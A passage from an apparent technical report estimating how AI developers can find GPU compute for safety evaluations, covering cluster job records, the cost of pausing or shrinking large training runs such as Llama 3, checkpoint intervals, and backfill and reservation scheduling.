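The largest difference is the amount of compute. The illustrative set of safety tests in the previous section took 278,000 GPU-hours for ten versions of a model. At the same speed per GPU, those tests would take about 20 months on the 19 GPUs that evaluation used on average in Kalos, or nearly five days on the whole cluster. A developer could plausibly fit the laboratory's quality tests into the gaps that pretraining leaves, but safety evaluations of that size would need a substantial allocation of their own.

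Evaluation runs lasting several days would probably fail more often too. Only 6.7% of the evaluation jobs in Kalos ended in an error, and none of those errors came from a faulty GPU or the links between GPUs. Hu and colleagues suggest that the jobs' short duration partly explains this. Longer runs are exposed to hardware faults for much more time, so a team planning them should allow a larger margin in its evaluation window or save the agent's state so that it can resume. The laboratory had already made saving a checkpoint far less disruptive for pretraining.

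Acme also ran no models for customers, because the laboratory used a separate cluster for that. A developer that tests a finished model on the machines that serve its users may avoid the training queue, but the evaluation then competes with customers' requests.

### Clusters in 2025 and 2026

More recent records also show that small jobs use little GPU time. *SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, 2026) describes a Japanese cluster with 800 Nvidia H100 GPUs, where a single project adapted two existing models of about 70 billion parameters for medical use. Between January and March 2025, single-node jobs made up 76.9% of jobs but only 1.8% of GPU time. Jobs on 17 or more nodes made up 3.3% of jobs and 73.3% of GPU time.

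The small jobs again underused their GPUs. Jobs on one and two nodes, which included evaluation and data preparation, spent 69% and 76% of their time with GPU utilisation below 20%, compared with 1.1% for the training jobs on 17 to 32 nodes. The study does not separate evaluation from the other small jobs, so it supports the HumanEval result only indirectly.

Konishi and colleagues also show why a scheduler may struggle to predict when a training run will free its machines. Jobs that users cancelled accounted for 73.5% of GPU time. Most of this was deliberate, because researchers do not know in advance how long a model should train, so they set a generous maximum and stop the run when its results level off or disappoint. Cancelled jobs also used over 60% of GPU resources in Acme. A run may therefore end long before its stated time limit, which makes the limit a poor basis for planning when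 an evaluation can start.

Early stopping also gives developers a reason to run some evaluations promptly. If a test result would lead researchers to stop a run on 256 GPUs, every hour of delay wastes 256 GPU-hours of training. The hypothetical batch of 60 tests used four GPU-hours, so giving such tests priority could save more training compute than it takes. The same argument applies to safety evaluation only if the developer is prepared to stop or change the run in response to the results.

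The Japanese project's demand for very large jobs fell as its work moved from pretraining to fine-tuning. From mid-February, it ran more jobs on three to 16 nodes. A developer with one project may therefore have more compute free for evaluation when its model is nearly ready for release. A laboratory that starts its next pretraining run as soon as the last one finishes would not have that spare compute.

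Evaluation had low priority at Alibaba in 2025 as well. In *Heterogeneity at Hyperscale*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied six months of records from a shared cluster with 155,410 GPUs. They group model evaluation with data generation under "offline inference", and 98.6% of jobs in that category had low priority, while 94.1% of training jobs had high priority.

The median wait in this cluster was one second, and 90% of high-priority tasks started within 101 seconds. The second figure excludes low-priority tasks, so it is weak evidence of how long evaluation jobs wait. Alibaba's records also exclude the pretraining of its largest models, which usually runs on dedicated clusters. The shared cluster still ran very large jobs, including one on more than 2,000 GPUs. A job of that size would have filled most of Kalos, but it took up little more than 1% of Alibaba's cluster. Dedicated clusters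 keep evaluation from queuing behind the largest pretraining runs, but management must still decide how many GPUs each cluster receives.

Spare GPUs are also less useful for testing large models. Li and colleagues found that about 5% of the idle GPUs at Alibaba could not serve a request for one GPU with eight CPU cores. For a request for eight GPUs with 128 cores, the share was 28%, mostly because the nodes had too few free CPU cores. A model with 7 billion parameters fits on a single GPU and can run on almost any idle one, but a frontier model may need one or more complete nodes. A cluster with many idle GPUs may therefore still be unable to test a frontier model.

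On another cluster, jobs that needed more GPUs waited longer, the reverse of the pattern on Acme. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026) followed the cluster's jobs for ten days and found a median wait of nearly two hours for a single GPU and two days for several, while the cluster used only 29% of its GPU computing capacity. An evaluation that needed several GPUs would have been among the slow jobs because of its size, even without a policy that favoured training. On both clusters, jobs queued while GPUs were idle, so buying more GPUs is not the only way to shorten the wait.

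Better forecasts can make some of that capacity usable. In a simulation in *Efficient Pre-Training of LLMs via Topology-Aware Communication Alignment*, the scheduler predicted how long other jobs would run and let short ones use the nodes it was holding for a pretraining job. By the time that job was due, other jobs occupied almost none of its nodes. Without the predictions, jobs waited longer and more nodes stood idle. The laboratory's quality tests would suit this method well because they were short and their running times were known. Long agent runs are harder to schedule because attempts at the same kind of task can take five hours or 84 hours. A firm time limit on each attempt would at least give the scheduler a latest time by which the node will be free.

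## The Llama 3 training run: what an interruption costs

A developer with no free machines for a safety evaluation can take them from pretraining, either by stopping the run or by continuing it on fewer chips. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives enough detail about one large run to estimate how much each option would delay training. Training systems have improved since, so its figures are a historical baseline.

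### 466 interruptions in 54 days

Meta pretrained the largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, on up to 16,384 Nvidia H100 GPUs. Over a recorded 54-day period, the job stopped 466 times, or about once every 2.8 hours. Of these stops, 419 were unexpected, and Meta attributes about 78% of those to confirmed or suspected hardware faults, most often in the GPUs. Software handled nearly all of the unexpected stops, and staff had to intervene significantly only three times.

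The other 47 stops, almost one a day, were planned, for example to upgrade firmware or change the training data. *TrainMover* (2024) also distinguishes planned interruptions, which the training system knows about in advance, from failures that crash it without warning. Deliberate stops are also routine at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) counts 9,582 manual restarts in three months to change code or data, 17.3% of all incidents. A stop for an evaluation would be unusual mainly because it would last much longer.

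Meta reports an effective training time (the share of elapsed time spent on useful training) of more than 90%, so the run lost at most 130 of its 1,296 hours. That averages under 17 minutes, or about 4,600 GPU-hours, for each of the 466 interruptions, including the time spent saving checkpoints. The total loss was at most about 2.1 million GPU-hours. The illustrative safety evaluation of ten model versions would have used 278,000 GPU-hours, about an eighth of that.

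Later runs lost less time. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 95% to 97% effective training time for a Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs. ByteDance reached up to 97% over three months on 9,600 GPUs.

Failures become more frequent as a run uses more GPUs. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling* assumes that one H100 fails about once in 50,000 hours. At that rate, a run on 16,384 GPUs fails every three hours and a run on a million GPUs every three minutes. But failure rates differ widely between clusters. According to *TrainMover*, Meta found an average of 7.9 hours between failures for jobs on 1,024 GPUs. That is only about three times the interval for Llama 3, even though Llama 3 used 16 times as many GPUs. A developer estimating the cost of a pause therefore needs failure data from its own cluster.

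### Why a tenth of the chips cannot simply leave

A model with 405 billion parameters does not fit on one GPU. In the main 16,384-GPU configuration, Meta split each layer's weights across eight GPUs and divided the model's 126 layers into 16 successive stages. Each copy of the model therefore occupied 128 GPUs, and if one became unavailable, the other 127 could not finish their calculation.

The run had 128 such groups. In each training step, they processed 2,048 sequences of text, 16 per group. All groups then combined their gradients (the corrections to the weights calculated from each group's text) and applied the same update. Because training was synchronous, a missing group would hold up the others.

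A tenth of the run is 1,638 GPUs. Picking them at random would break practically every group. Removing 13 whole groups, or 1,664 GPUs, would leave 115 intact, but the run still could not have continued unchanged. Each group held part of the optimizer state, the running statistics that the training method keeps for every weight, so removing groups would remove some of that state. The 2,048 sequences also do not divide evenly among 115 groups. Meta would have had to stop the job, redivide its state among the remaining groups and restart from a checkpoint.

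The effect of removing machines also depends on their position in the network. Within a pod of 3,072 GPUs, all GPUs could communicate at full bandwidth, but the links between pods were oversubscribed by a factor of seven. Meta therefore placed the GPUs that exchanged the most data closest together. Removing machines in a way that disrupts this arrangement can force more traffic onto the slower links. The evaluation also needs machines that are near each other, because the model doesn't fit on one server. At two bytes per parameter, it takes up 810 gigabytes, and each of Meta's eight-GPU servers has 640 gigabytes of GPU memory.

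Meta's cluster had about 24,600 GPUs, so roughly 8,200 were outside the run. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* does not describe what those GPUs were used for. They could have finished the 278,000 GPU-hours of tests in about 34 hours without interrupting pretraining, though this might have delayed other work.

### Training with one replica missing

It is easier to borrow chips from a run that consists of complete replicas, each holding all the weights and the full optimizer state. Suppose a run on 16,384 GPUs has 16 identical replicas of 1,024 GPUs. Removing one reduces throughput by a sixteenth, or about 6%. The batch, the amount of text used for each update, shrinks from 16 million tokens to 15 million. Alternatively, the other replicas can process the missing share, which keeps the batch at 16 million tokens but makes each step about 7% longer.

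A smaller batch gives a noisier gradient, so the developer may want to reduce the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. One rule is to multiply the learning rate by the square root of the share of replicas still working. With 15 of 16 replicas working, this lowers the rate by about 3%.

Meta has built a system of this kind. Salpekar and colleagues tested it once at full scale, on about 98,000 GPUs in four buildings, divided into 12 replicas of 8,192 each. They killed one replica, and the other 11 kept training at the same speed per GPU. A returning replica copies the current weights from the others while they work on the next step. It contributes a gradient of zero to that step and receives the combined update, so it ends the step with the same weights as the rest.

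The changeover still stalls the whole run. In the test, training stopped for about three minutes when the replica failed and for about 100 seconds when it returned. Meta traced 90 seconds of the first stall to a bug and a power-control feature. It had fixed the bug and found a solution for the power-control problem, but had not yet repeated the test. Without those 90 seconds, the two stalls would add up to about three minutes, compared with ten for restarting the whole run.

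Salpekar and colleagues estimate that this raises effective training time from 44% to 80% if a failure occurs every 18 minutes. In each 18-minute cycle, the run trains for eight minutes with 12 replicas and seven minutes with 11, and stalls for three. The benefit is much smaller when failures are rarer. Their 32,000-GPU job had 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers. At eight GPUs per server, the same rate would mean a failure every 51 minutes in the larger run. Effective training time would then be about 80% with ordinary synchronous training and about 93% with the new method.

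The stall caused by a planned loan is the same length however long the loan lasts, so longer loans are more efficient. Lending one replica for a day gives the evaluation about 197,000 GPU-hours, while a three-minute stall of the full run wastes about 4,900, or 2.5% of the amount lent. For a one-hour loan, the stall wastes the equivalent of 60% of the amount lent. A planned departure could shorten the stall, because the system spends the first 60 seconds after a failure waiting to confirm that the replica has gone.

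It is harder to test whether a long absence harms the model. Salpekar and colleagues trained small models, with three billion active parameters, on 256 GPUs and repeatedly removed one or three replicas. The longest absences lasted 4,000 steps, which would take about 22 hours at the large run's 20 seconds per step, about as long as a day's loan. Progress fluctuated, but the finished models were not distinguishably worse than the baseline. The result is encouraging, although a small model may tolerate missing replicas better than a model with trillions of parameters.

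Smaller replicas would let a developer lend chips in smaller amounts, but every replica needs memory for a full copy of the training state, which is why Meta settled on 10 to 20 replicas. Meta also requires the run to train on each piece of data exactly once, so a replica that returns after a day resumes its own share of the data where it left off and may still be working through it when the others have finished. Meta considers this a minor problem for short failures, but for long loans a developer would probably have to redistribute the data.

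Redundant computation is another way to keep a run going without some of its machines. *SPARe* (Lee, Chen et al., 2026) proposes giving each piece of data to several groups of machines, so that if one group's result is missing, the others can supply it. In simulations of up to 600,000 GPUs, this shortened training by 40% to 50% compared with traditional replication. But it doubled or tripled the computation, which is far too much just to free chips for an occasional evaluation.

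### The price of a planned pause

If the run has no removable replicas, the developer has to stop all of it. The cost to training is:

**GPU-hours = GPUs × (saving + lost work + restart + pause)**

All four times are in hours. Lost work is the training done since the last checkpoint, which the run must repeat. It is close to zero in a planned pause, because the run can save a checkpoint just before it stops.

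Suppose that saving takes one minute and restarting takes ten; Meta did not publish either figure for Llama 3. Pausing 16,384 GPUs for a 24-hour evaluation would then take about 396,000 GPU-hours from training. Saving and restarting would use only about 3,000 of these, leaving the rest available for the evaluation. In long pauses, most of the waste comes from GPUs that the evaluation leaves idle.

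The table applies the formula to one model version from the earlier example, which needs 27,800 GPU-hours of tests. The row with a missing replica assumes a three-minute stall.

| Where the machines come from | GPUs | Evaluation takes | Delay to training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole run pauses, tests split perfectly | 16,384 | 1.7 hours | 1.9 hours |
| Whole run pauses, longest attempt lasts 10 hours | 16,384 | 10 hours | 10.2 hours |
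| One of 16 replicas leaves, longest attempt lasts 10 hours | 1,024 | 27 hours | 1.7 hours |
| Machines outside the run, longest attempt lasts 10 hours | 8,192 | 10 hours | None |

If the tests can be split perfectly across the GPUs, pausing the whole run delays training by about as much as lending one replica, and the results arrive a day sooner. But a single ten-hour attempt at a task keeps the whole run paused until it finishes, and the evaluation then uses only 17% of the GPU time reserved for it. For long agent tasks, it is therefore much better to lend a small share of the GPUs for longer than to pause the whole run briefly. A developer that still wants to pause could use the idle GPUs for other research, which would reduce the waste but not the delay.

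### How often to save a checkpoint

An unexpected failure also destroys the work done since the last checkpoint. Saving more often reduces that loss, but each save may interrupt training. In 1974 J. W. Young published a formula for the checkpoint interval that best balances the two. *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2024) gives a short derivation of it.

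Let F be the average time between failures, S the time that each save holds up training, T the interval between checkpoints and R the recovery time. Between two failures the run makes F ÷ T saves. A failure strikes, on average, halfway between two checkpoints, so the run repeats T ÷ 2 of work. The time lost per failure is:

**Lost time = (F ÷ T) × S + T ÷ 2 + R**

As T grows, the first term falls and the second rises. Setting the derivative with respect to T to zero gives −FS ÷ T² + ½ = 0, and therefore:

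**T = √(2 × S × F)**

With a one-minute save and 2.8 hours (168 minutes) between failures, the best interval between saves is the square root of 2 × 1 × 168, or about 18 minutes. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) points out that the time lost is smallest when the two parts that depend on the interval, saving and repeating work, are equal. Here each takes about nine minutes per failure.

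| Checkpoint every | Time spent saving | Work repeated | Total per failure, before recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 16.8 minutes | 5 minutes | 21.8 minutes |
| 18 minutes | 9.3 minutes | 9 minutes | 18.3 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 5.6 minutes | 15 minutes | 20.6 minutes |
| 60 minutes | 2.8 minutes | 30 minutes | 32.8 minutes |

The exact interval matters little near the optimum. Saxena and colleagues also derive a version that accounts for recovery and maximises the share of time spent on useful work. With a ten-minute recovery, it gives an interval of about 20 minutes.

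The Llama 3 run must have lost less time than this example, since it lost under 17 minutes per interruption, including recovery. This is probably because each save delayed training by much less than a minute. Only this "exposed" time counts in Young's formula, because the software can write most of a checkpoint in the background. If recovery took ten minutes, an exposed time of about nine seconds would be enough to match Meta's figure.

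Software from the Acme team at Shanghai AI Laboratory copies the training state to the machines' main memory, lets training resume, and then writes the copy to remote storage in the background. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* reports that this cut checkpoint time by a factor of 3.6 to 58.7 for models with 7 billion and 123 billion parameters, excluding the time spent writing to storage. The same speedup on the one-minute save would shorten Young's interval from 18 minutes to between 10 and 2.4 minutes and reduce the loss per failure in the same proportion.

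In a test on 16,384 GPUs, ByteDance's system saved a checkpoint after every step and held up training for 0.02 seconds each time. It keeps copies in each machine's own memory and in another machine's, so a failed run can restart without fetching them from remote storage. Before a pause in which other jobs take over the machines, the developer should still write a full copy to storage. Saxena and colleagues recommend keeping more than one checkpoint, because an undetected fault can spoil the latest one.

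### Starting the pause at a failure

Failures stop a large run every few hours anyway, so the developer could wait for the next one to begin the evaluation. By then the run has already lost the work since its last checkpoint and has to restart anyway, so pausing then avoids a second restart and an extra checkpoint. With the assumed times, this saves 11 minutes, or about 3,000 GPU-hours on 16,384 GPUs.

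Waiting for a failure to avoid those 11 minutes is worthwhile for the 1.7-hour evaluation, because they would make the pause about a tenth longer. It is hardly worthwhile for a 24-hour pause, where they would add less than 1%.

ByteDance already handles some changes to its training code this way. Engineers stop the run immediately for urgent changes, such as bug fixes, but less urgent ones wait for the next failure or a time limit, such as 24 hours, whichever comes first. If failures occur at random every 2.8 hours on average, the chance of waiting more than eight hours is about 6%, and the chance of reaching the 24-hour limit is less than 1 in 5,000.

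A developer's own team could keep a set of automated tests ready and start them the next time the run fails. But failures are random, and outside testers and expert graders need a date, which a reservation can give them. And if a developer pauses because the model has behaved dangerously, as in some of OpenAI's pauses in 2026, it would make no sense to wait for a hardware fault.

### Spare machines and quick restarts

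Restart time depends partly on how long it takes to get machines back. Salpekar and colleagues found that returning all GPUs to Meta's internal cloud and requesting them again could take up to five minutes. Meta therefore keeps some GPUs ready to replace failed ones. Such hot spares are idle most of the time, so a developer might be tempted to use them for evaluation.

Training runs usually have too few spare machines for safety evaluation. *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports keeping four spare nodes beside the 60 used to train an open model with 65 billion parameters. ByteDance needs proportionally fewer spares at large scale, because its machines usually fail one at a time. It estimates how many might fail together and keeps enough spares to cover 99% of cases. For a job on 1,024 machines with 16 GPUs each, that means four spare machines, or 64 GPUs, which would take 18 days to complete 27,800 GPU-hours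 of tests.

ByteDance's spares also have the training software installed and wait in a low-power sleep mode. If they are running an evaluation when a failure occurs, the training run has to wait while they stop the tests and prepare to join, which might leave thousands of GPUs idle. Hot spares are therefore suitable only for small best-effort jobs that can stop within seconds.

Restarting in place saves more. When ByteDance engineers changed the training code, cancelling and requeueing a 16,384-GPU job took 768 seconds of scheduling time. Keeping the machines and their software environment reduced this to 65 seconds, saving about 3,200 GPU-hours per restart. An evaluation could keep this advantage if it ran alongside the dormant training environment, but probably not if it started as a separate job on freshly released machines.

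A developer that gives machines back to a shared cluster during a pause may also have to wait to get them back. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) describes training models with 2, 7 and 40 billion parameters on a new cluster. Once other users had access, every restarted job had to queue until enough nodes were free. A developer that pauses a run should therefore reserve the same machines for when it resumes, or an evaluation of a few hours could delay training for much longer.

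Running the tests inside the training job avoids the handover, but a fault during testing can hold up training. A ByteDance job hung during an evaluation of the model's general abilities. The company's software traced the problem to a group of six machines, replaced them with spares and restarted the run. After several days of further tests, engineers found defective GPU cores in two of the six.

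### From a training checkpoint to a testable model

Testers can examine a checkpoint on other machines while training continues, so pausing the run is useful only if they need its chips or the developer wants the results before training further. But a checkpoint from the middle of pretraining is not ready for a safety evaluation.

Converting the checkpoint's format is the easier part. A training checkpoint spreads the weights over thousands of files or memory locations and includes optimizer state that testers do not need, so software must extract the weights and rearrange them for inference. The checkpoint must also be in permanent storage. Salpekar and colleagues' system writes one there every 100 steps, or about every 33 minutes, which is frequent enough for any evaluation schedule.

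The larger difficulty is that the model is unfinished. Llama 3 spent most of pretraining on texts of up to 8,192 tokens. Meta extended this to 128,000 tokens in six stages near the end, using about 800 billion tokens of training data. An agent working on a long hacking task accumulates far more text than an early checkpoint can handle, so the checkpoint would fail the test for a reason that won't apply to the released model.

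At the very end of pretraining, Meta gradually reduced the learning rate to zero and averaged several checkpoints to produce the final pretrained model. It then ran six rounds of post-training to train the model to follow instructions, hold conversations and use tools. Each round used new examples and human preferences, some collected with the latest version of the model.

Testers of an early checkpoint can approximate some of this. They can copy the checkpoint, train the copy briefly while lowering the learning rate, and fine-tune it on instruction and tool-use data left over from an earlier model. This work needs its own GPUs and engineers, which the developer must include in the evaluation window. But the later stages of training may still add a capability that the early checkpoint lacks, so a low score on the checkpoint does not rule out that capability in the finished model.

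### Why reinforcement learning can give up machines more easily

In each step of reinforcement learning, generation workers use the current model to attempt tasks, then a trainer scores the attempts and updates the weights. Like a pretraining run, the trainer uses closely connected GPUs that must all work together. Each generation worker has its own copy of the model, so if one stops, the others continue.

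Some developers already use preemptible machines for generation. *RLBoost* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) keeps the trainer on reserved GPUs and adds generation workers whenever spare GPUs are available. A new worker can fetch the latest weights and join mid-step. The system collects answers token by token, so if the scheduler takes a machine away, another worker continues the unfinished answer. In tests with models of 8 to 32 billion parameters, the extra machines raised training throughput by a factor of 1.51 to 1.97.

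Judging by the same figures, training would fall back to between 51% and 66% of its boosted speed if an evaluation took all the extra workers, but it would not stop. Lending fewer would slow it less. Wu and colleagues found that generation took up to 73% of the time when the same GPUs did both kinds of work. If generation also took 73% of each step on separate machines, and its speed were proportional to the number of machines, lending a tenth of them would make each step about 8% longer. A synchronous pretraining run without removable replicas would have to stop and restart to release the same share.

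Generation workers are also well suited to evaluation because they already run the inference software, hold the weights in the right format and, for agent tasks, have access to tools and test environments. The developer would have to stop sending new weights to the workers it lends, so that the whole evaluation tests the same version of the model.

Checkpoints are also less of a burden. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Role-Based Fault Tolerance System for LLM RL Post-Training*, save one after every step. A step can last minutes or hours, but saving pauses the trainer for at most about five seconds. Every version of the model is therefore available for testing, and a planned stop between steps loses no training work.

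Their system restarts only the part that has failed. If a generation worker breaks down, the system replaces that machine. If a trainer machine breaks down, all trainer machines restart, but the generation workers keep going, and one of them can replace the broken machine. On 256 GPUs, with a trainer failure in every tenth step, effective training time was over 80%, compared with 60% for ByteDance's method of restarting the whole job. A developer that lends generation workers to an evaluation should keep a few back to replace broken trainer machines.

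## Reserved windows with advance notice: a scheduling study and a worked example

A developer usually knows weeks ahead roughly when a model will be ready for testing. With that much notice, it can have machines free when testing starts without stopping a training run. Operators of scientific supercomputers face a similar problem because they run urgent jobs on the same machines as long simulations. Researchers have measured the drawbacks of several solutions.

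### How EASY backfill protects one job

Backfill comes from EASY, the scheduler of an IBM supercomputer at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. Mu'alem and Feitelson (2001), in *Utilization, Predictability, Workloads, and User Runtime Estimates in Scheduling the IBM SP2*, set out its steps:

1. Sort the running jobs by the time they should end.
2. Go down this list, adding up the nodes that come free, until there are enough for the first job in the queue. The time at which this happens is the "shadow time", when the first job should start.
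3. Count the nodes that will be left over at the shadow time. These are the "extra nodes".
4. Go through the rest of the queue in order. Start a job early if it fits on the free nodes and will end by the shadow time, or if it needs no more than the extra nodes and these are free now.

The scheduler repeats the procedure whenever a job arrives or ends.

Suppose a cluster has 100 nodes. One job holds 50 of them until hour 4, another holds 30 until hour 10, and 20 are free. A 48-hour evaluation that needs 60 nodes is first in the queue. At hour 4 there will be 70 free nodes, so the shadow time is hour 4 and there are ten extra nodes. Either a job that needs 20 nodes for three hours or one that needs ten nodes for three days can start now. A job that needs 15 nodes for six hours has to wait.

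EASY protects only the first job in the queue. A second job that needs 40 nodes could start at hour 10, on the ten extra nodes and the 30 that come free. But if the three-day job has taken the extra nodes, the second job has to wait until the evaluation ends at hour 52. Mu'alem and Feitelson show that such delays have no fixed limit, because later arrivals can keep overtaking a job until it reaches the front. Conservative backfill gives every job a reservation, so it would hold back the three-day job. Slurm in principle uses conservative backfill, according to *Plan-based Job Scheduling for Supercomputers with Shared Burst Buffers* (2021).

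Both versions rely on the time limits that users set. Tsafrir, Etsion and Feitelson explain in *Backfilling Using System-Generated Predictions Rather Than User Runtime Estimates* that schedulers kill jobs that exceed their limits, because an overrun would break the reservation. Users therefore ask for more time than they need, often in round figures, and 90% of jobs use the same 20 values.

Surprisingly, Mu'alem and Feitelson found that backfill performed better on average when users greatly overestimated their jobs' running times. Tsafrir and colleagues traced this to short jobs, which move forward while the start of the first job in the queue is gradually delayed. The average wait falls, but the job that the reservation should protect, which could well be a large evaluation, waits longer.

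### The price of a fixed date

A backfill reservation gives a job the earliest start the scheduler can find, but outside testers need a reservation for a date they can choose in advance. Smith, Foster and Taylor, in *Scheduling with Advanced Reservations*, measured how such reservations affect other users by replaying 1995 and 1996 job records from three supercomputer centres. They turned a random 10% or 20% of the jobs into reservations and did not let these delay any job already in the queue.

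With backfill, the average wait of the remaining jobs rose by 9% when a tenth of the jobs were reservations and by 37% when a fifth were. Without backfill, the increases were 13% and 62%. When a tenth of the jobs were reservations, the reservations also started an average of 211 minutes later than users had requested.

Giving reservations priority over the queue cut the average gap between the requested and actual times by 89% on the Argonne records, but other jobs waited 22% longer. In a separate test, the scheduler could interrupt jobs and restart them later. This reduced the gap by 55% and the average wait by 7%, even though interrupted jobs had to start over.

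The users in this simulation asked for machines at most a few hours ahead. An evaluation team that books a month ahead would find few competing commitments and would probably get the date it wanted. The increase in other users' waits is harder to avoid, because they can't use the reserved machines no matter how early the team books.

### Six ways to handle an urgent job

*Hybrid Workload Scheduling on HPC Systems* (Fan, Lan and colleagues, 2021) studies how a scheduler for high-performance computing (HPC) should use short notice of an urgent job. It distinguishes three types of job. An on-demand job must start almost immediately, for example to analyse data from a scientific experiment. A rigid job, such as a synchronous pretraining run, needs a fixed number of nodes throughout. A malleable job, such as a search that tries many training settings independently, can shrink or grow while it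 runs.

The scheduler acts when it receives advance notice of an on-demand job, at the job's estimated arrival time, when the job actually arrives and when it completes. The notice comes 15 to 30 minutes ahead and includes the job's size, running time and expected arrival time.

Fan and colleagues compare three responses to the notice:

- **Do nothing (N).** The scheduler waits until the job arrives.
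- **Collect until actual arrival (CUA).** It sets aside free nodes, and then nodes that other jobs release as they finish, until it has enough or the job arrives.
- **Collect until predicted arrival (CUP).** It works out which nodes will come free by the expected time and preempts other jobs to make up any shortage. Where it can, it stops a rigid job just after a checkpoint.

Other jobs can backfill the nodes that the scheduler has set aside, but it stops them as soon as the on-demand job arrives.

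If there are still too few nodes when the evaluation arrives, the scheduler can preempt running jobs, starting with those that would lose least (PAA), or it can first try to shrink malleable jobs and preempt only if that doesn't free enough nodes (SPAA). Suppose an evaluation is 240 nodes short and six malleable jobs each hold 100 nodes, with a minimum of 20. Under SPAA, each job gives up 40 nodes and continues on 60.

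When the on-demand job ends, the scheduler returns its nodes to the jobs that gave them up, if those jobs can still use them. If the on-demand job has not arrived ten minutes after its estimated time, the scheduler releases the nodes held for it.

The three responses to notice and the two on arrival make six mechanisms:

| Response to notice | Preempt on arrival | Shrink first, then preempt |
|---|---|---|
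| Do nothing | N&PAA: worst overall | N&SPAA: shortest time to completion for rigid jobs |
| Collect until actual arrival | CUA&PAA: fewer rigid jobs preempted | CUA&SPAA: higher utilisation, far fewer malleable jobs preempted |
| Collect until predicted arrival | CUP&PAA: usually slightly worse than CUA&PAA | CUP&SPAA: usually slightly worse than CUA&SPAA |

### What the simulation found

Fan and colleagues used CQSim, a scheduling simulator, to test the mechanisms on a year of job records from Theta, an Argonne supercomputer with 4,392 nodes. The records did not show which jobs were urgent or malleable, so the researchers assigned types by project: 10% of projects submitted on-demand jobs, 60% rigid jobs and 30% malleable jobs. They reassigned any on-demand job that needed more than half the machine to another type. For comparison, they ran ordinary EASY backfill, which treated all jobs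 alike.

| | EASY backfill | The six mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| On-demand jobs that start at once | 22.69% | About 98% |
| Utilisation, excluding lost work | 83.93% | Up to 90% |
| Average time from submission to completion | 15.6 hours | Up to about 22 hours |

All six mechanisms started nearly all the on-demand jobs immediately, including the two that did not use advance notice. Prompt starts therefore depend on preempting or shrinking other jobs, while notice reduces the harm to those jobs. Without notice, the scheduler more often had to stop large jobs, which then had difficulty getting all their nodes back. The remaining 2% of on-demand jobs could not start immediately because they and the on-demand jobs already running needed more nodes than the whole machine had.

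The other jobs took longer to complete, which accounts for the rise from 15.6 to about 22 hours. The scheduler preempted malleable jobs noticeably more often than rigid ones, because malleable jobs lose less when they stop. Malleable jobs still finished sooner than rigid jobs under the four mechanisms that collect nodes in advance, since they could start or resume on whatever nodes were free.

The higher utilisation is less clearly due to how the scheduler treated urgent jobs. EASY backfill kept malleable jobs at a fixed size, while the new mechanisms let them run on fewer nodes. Part of the gain may come from that flexibility, and a developer with few malleable jobs might not see that part. The simulation also assumed that shrinking a job adds no overhead and that a job's speed is proportional to its number of nodes.

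CUA did not need exact notice. It performed best when most on-demand jobs arrived late, because it then had longer to collect nodes. CUP needed accurate notice. Suppose it stops a job at 13:40, just after a checkpoint, to make room for an evaluation due at 14:00. The stopped job repeats no work, but its nodes are idle for 20 minutes unless a short job can fill them. If the evaluation is two hours late, they may be idle for two hours and 20 minutes.

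### From an on-demand job to a safety evaluation

A safety evaluation resembles Fan and colleagues' on-demand job in most respects. The developer gives notice by announcing when it expects the checkpoint. The estimated arrival is the planned start of testing, and the actual arrival is when a testable version of the model is ready. The job is complete when the last attempt ends, although experts may still be grading the answers.

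However, safety evaluations usually come with weeks of notice instead of half an hour. The scheduler can then collect nodes as other jobs finish and may not need to preempt any jobs. For example, Kokolis and colleagues report that Meta's research clusters limit jobs to seven days, so every node comes free at least once a week.

An evaluation may also last much longer than an urgent data analysis. A job that loses its nodes for ten days is delayed far more than one that loses them for an hour, so the average delay on Theta is a poor guide to the delay from a long evaluation. But an evaluation made up of thousands of separate attempts is itself malleable, meaning it can begin on 200 GPUs and expand as others come free. This makes it easier to schedule than a job that needs all its nodes at once.

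The rule that releases nodes ten minutes after a missed start would be a poor fit for safety evaluation. It keeps a supercomputer's nodes from sitting idle when users never appear, but a model that is three days late still needs testing. Slurm has a similar option that deletes a reservation if no job uses it within five minutes of the start, and an evaluation team should make sure it is off.

Fan and colleagues' preemption list also includes every running rigid and malleable job, so a developer that wants to protect pretraining has to remove that run from the list. *DeepShare* (2026), a scheduler for clusters shared by several groups, never preempts a guaranteed job. It chooses which best-effort jobs to preempt by cost and tries to avoid those close to finishing. A developer could give guaranteed status to both the pretraining run and the evaluation, and run experiments as best-effort jobs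 on the remaining machines.

### Large jobs without a reservation

An experiment on a cluster of 8,000 GPUs illustrates what can happen to an evaluation that has no such protection. *Kant* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheduler from the Chinese company ZTE and compares three ways of running a queue of jobs that each needed between one and 2,048 GPUs.

- **Strict FIFO** (first in, first out) starts jobs in order of priority and arrival. If the first one does not fit, everything behind it waits.
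- **Best-Effort FIFO** lets smaller jobs pass the first one whenever they fit, without any reservation or preemption.
- **Backfill** also lets smaller jobs pass. Once the first job has waited longer than a set time, the scheduler preempts the jobs that overtook it.

In this experiment, waits for jobs of 1,024 and 2,048 GPUs rose significantly under Best-Effort FIFO, because small jobs kept taking GPUs before enough were free for a large one, and there was no limit on how long the large one could wait. Under Kant's Backfill, waiting times remained stable, and the median share of GPU-hours that jobs occupied was about 3.6% higher than under Strict FIFO.

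EASY's backfill keeps the start time of the first job in the queue free by not starting jobs that would run past it. Kant's Backfill starts such jobs and stops them if the first job waits too long, so the scheduler needs no estimates of running time but loses some work to preemption. Neither method guarantees a start date, since a job first has to reach the front of the queue.

An evaluation that needs 1,250 GPUs would be in the range of job sizes that Best-Effort FIFO delayed if it had to start as a single job. If testers split it into many small jobs, these could start sooner on whatever GPUs were free, but the team would not know how many GPUs it would have on a given day or when the last test would finish.

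### 300,000 GPU-hours in ten days
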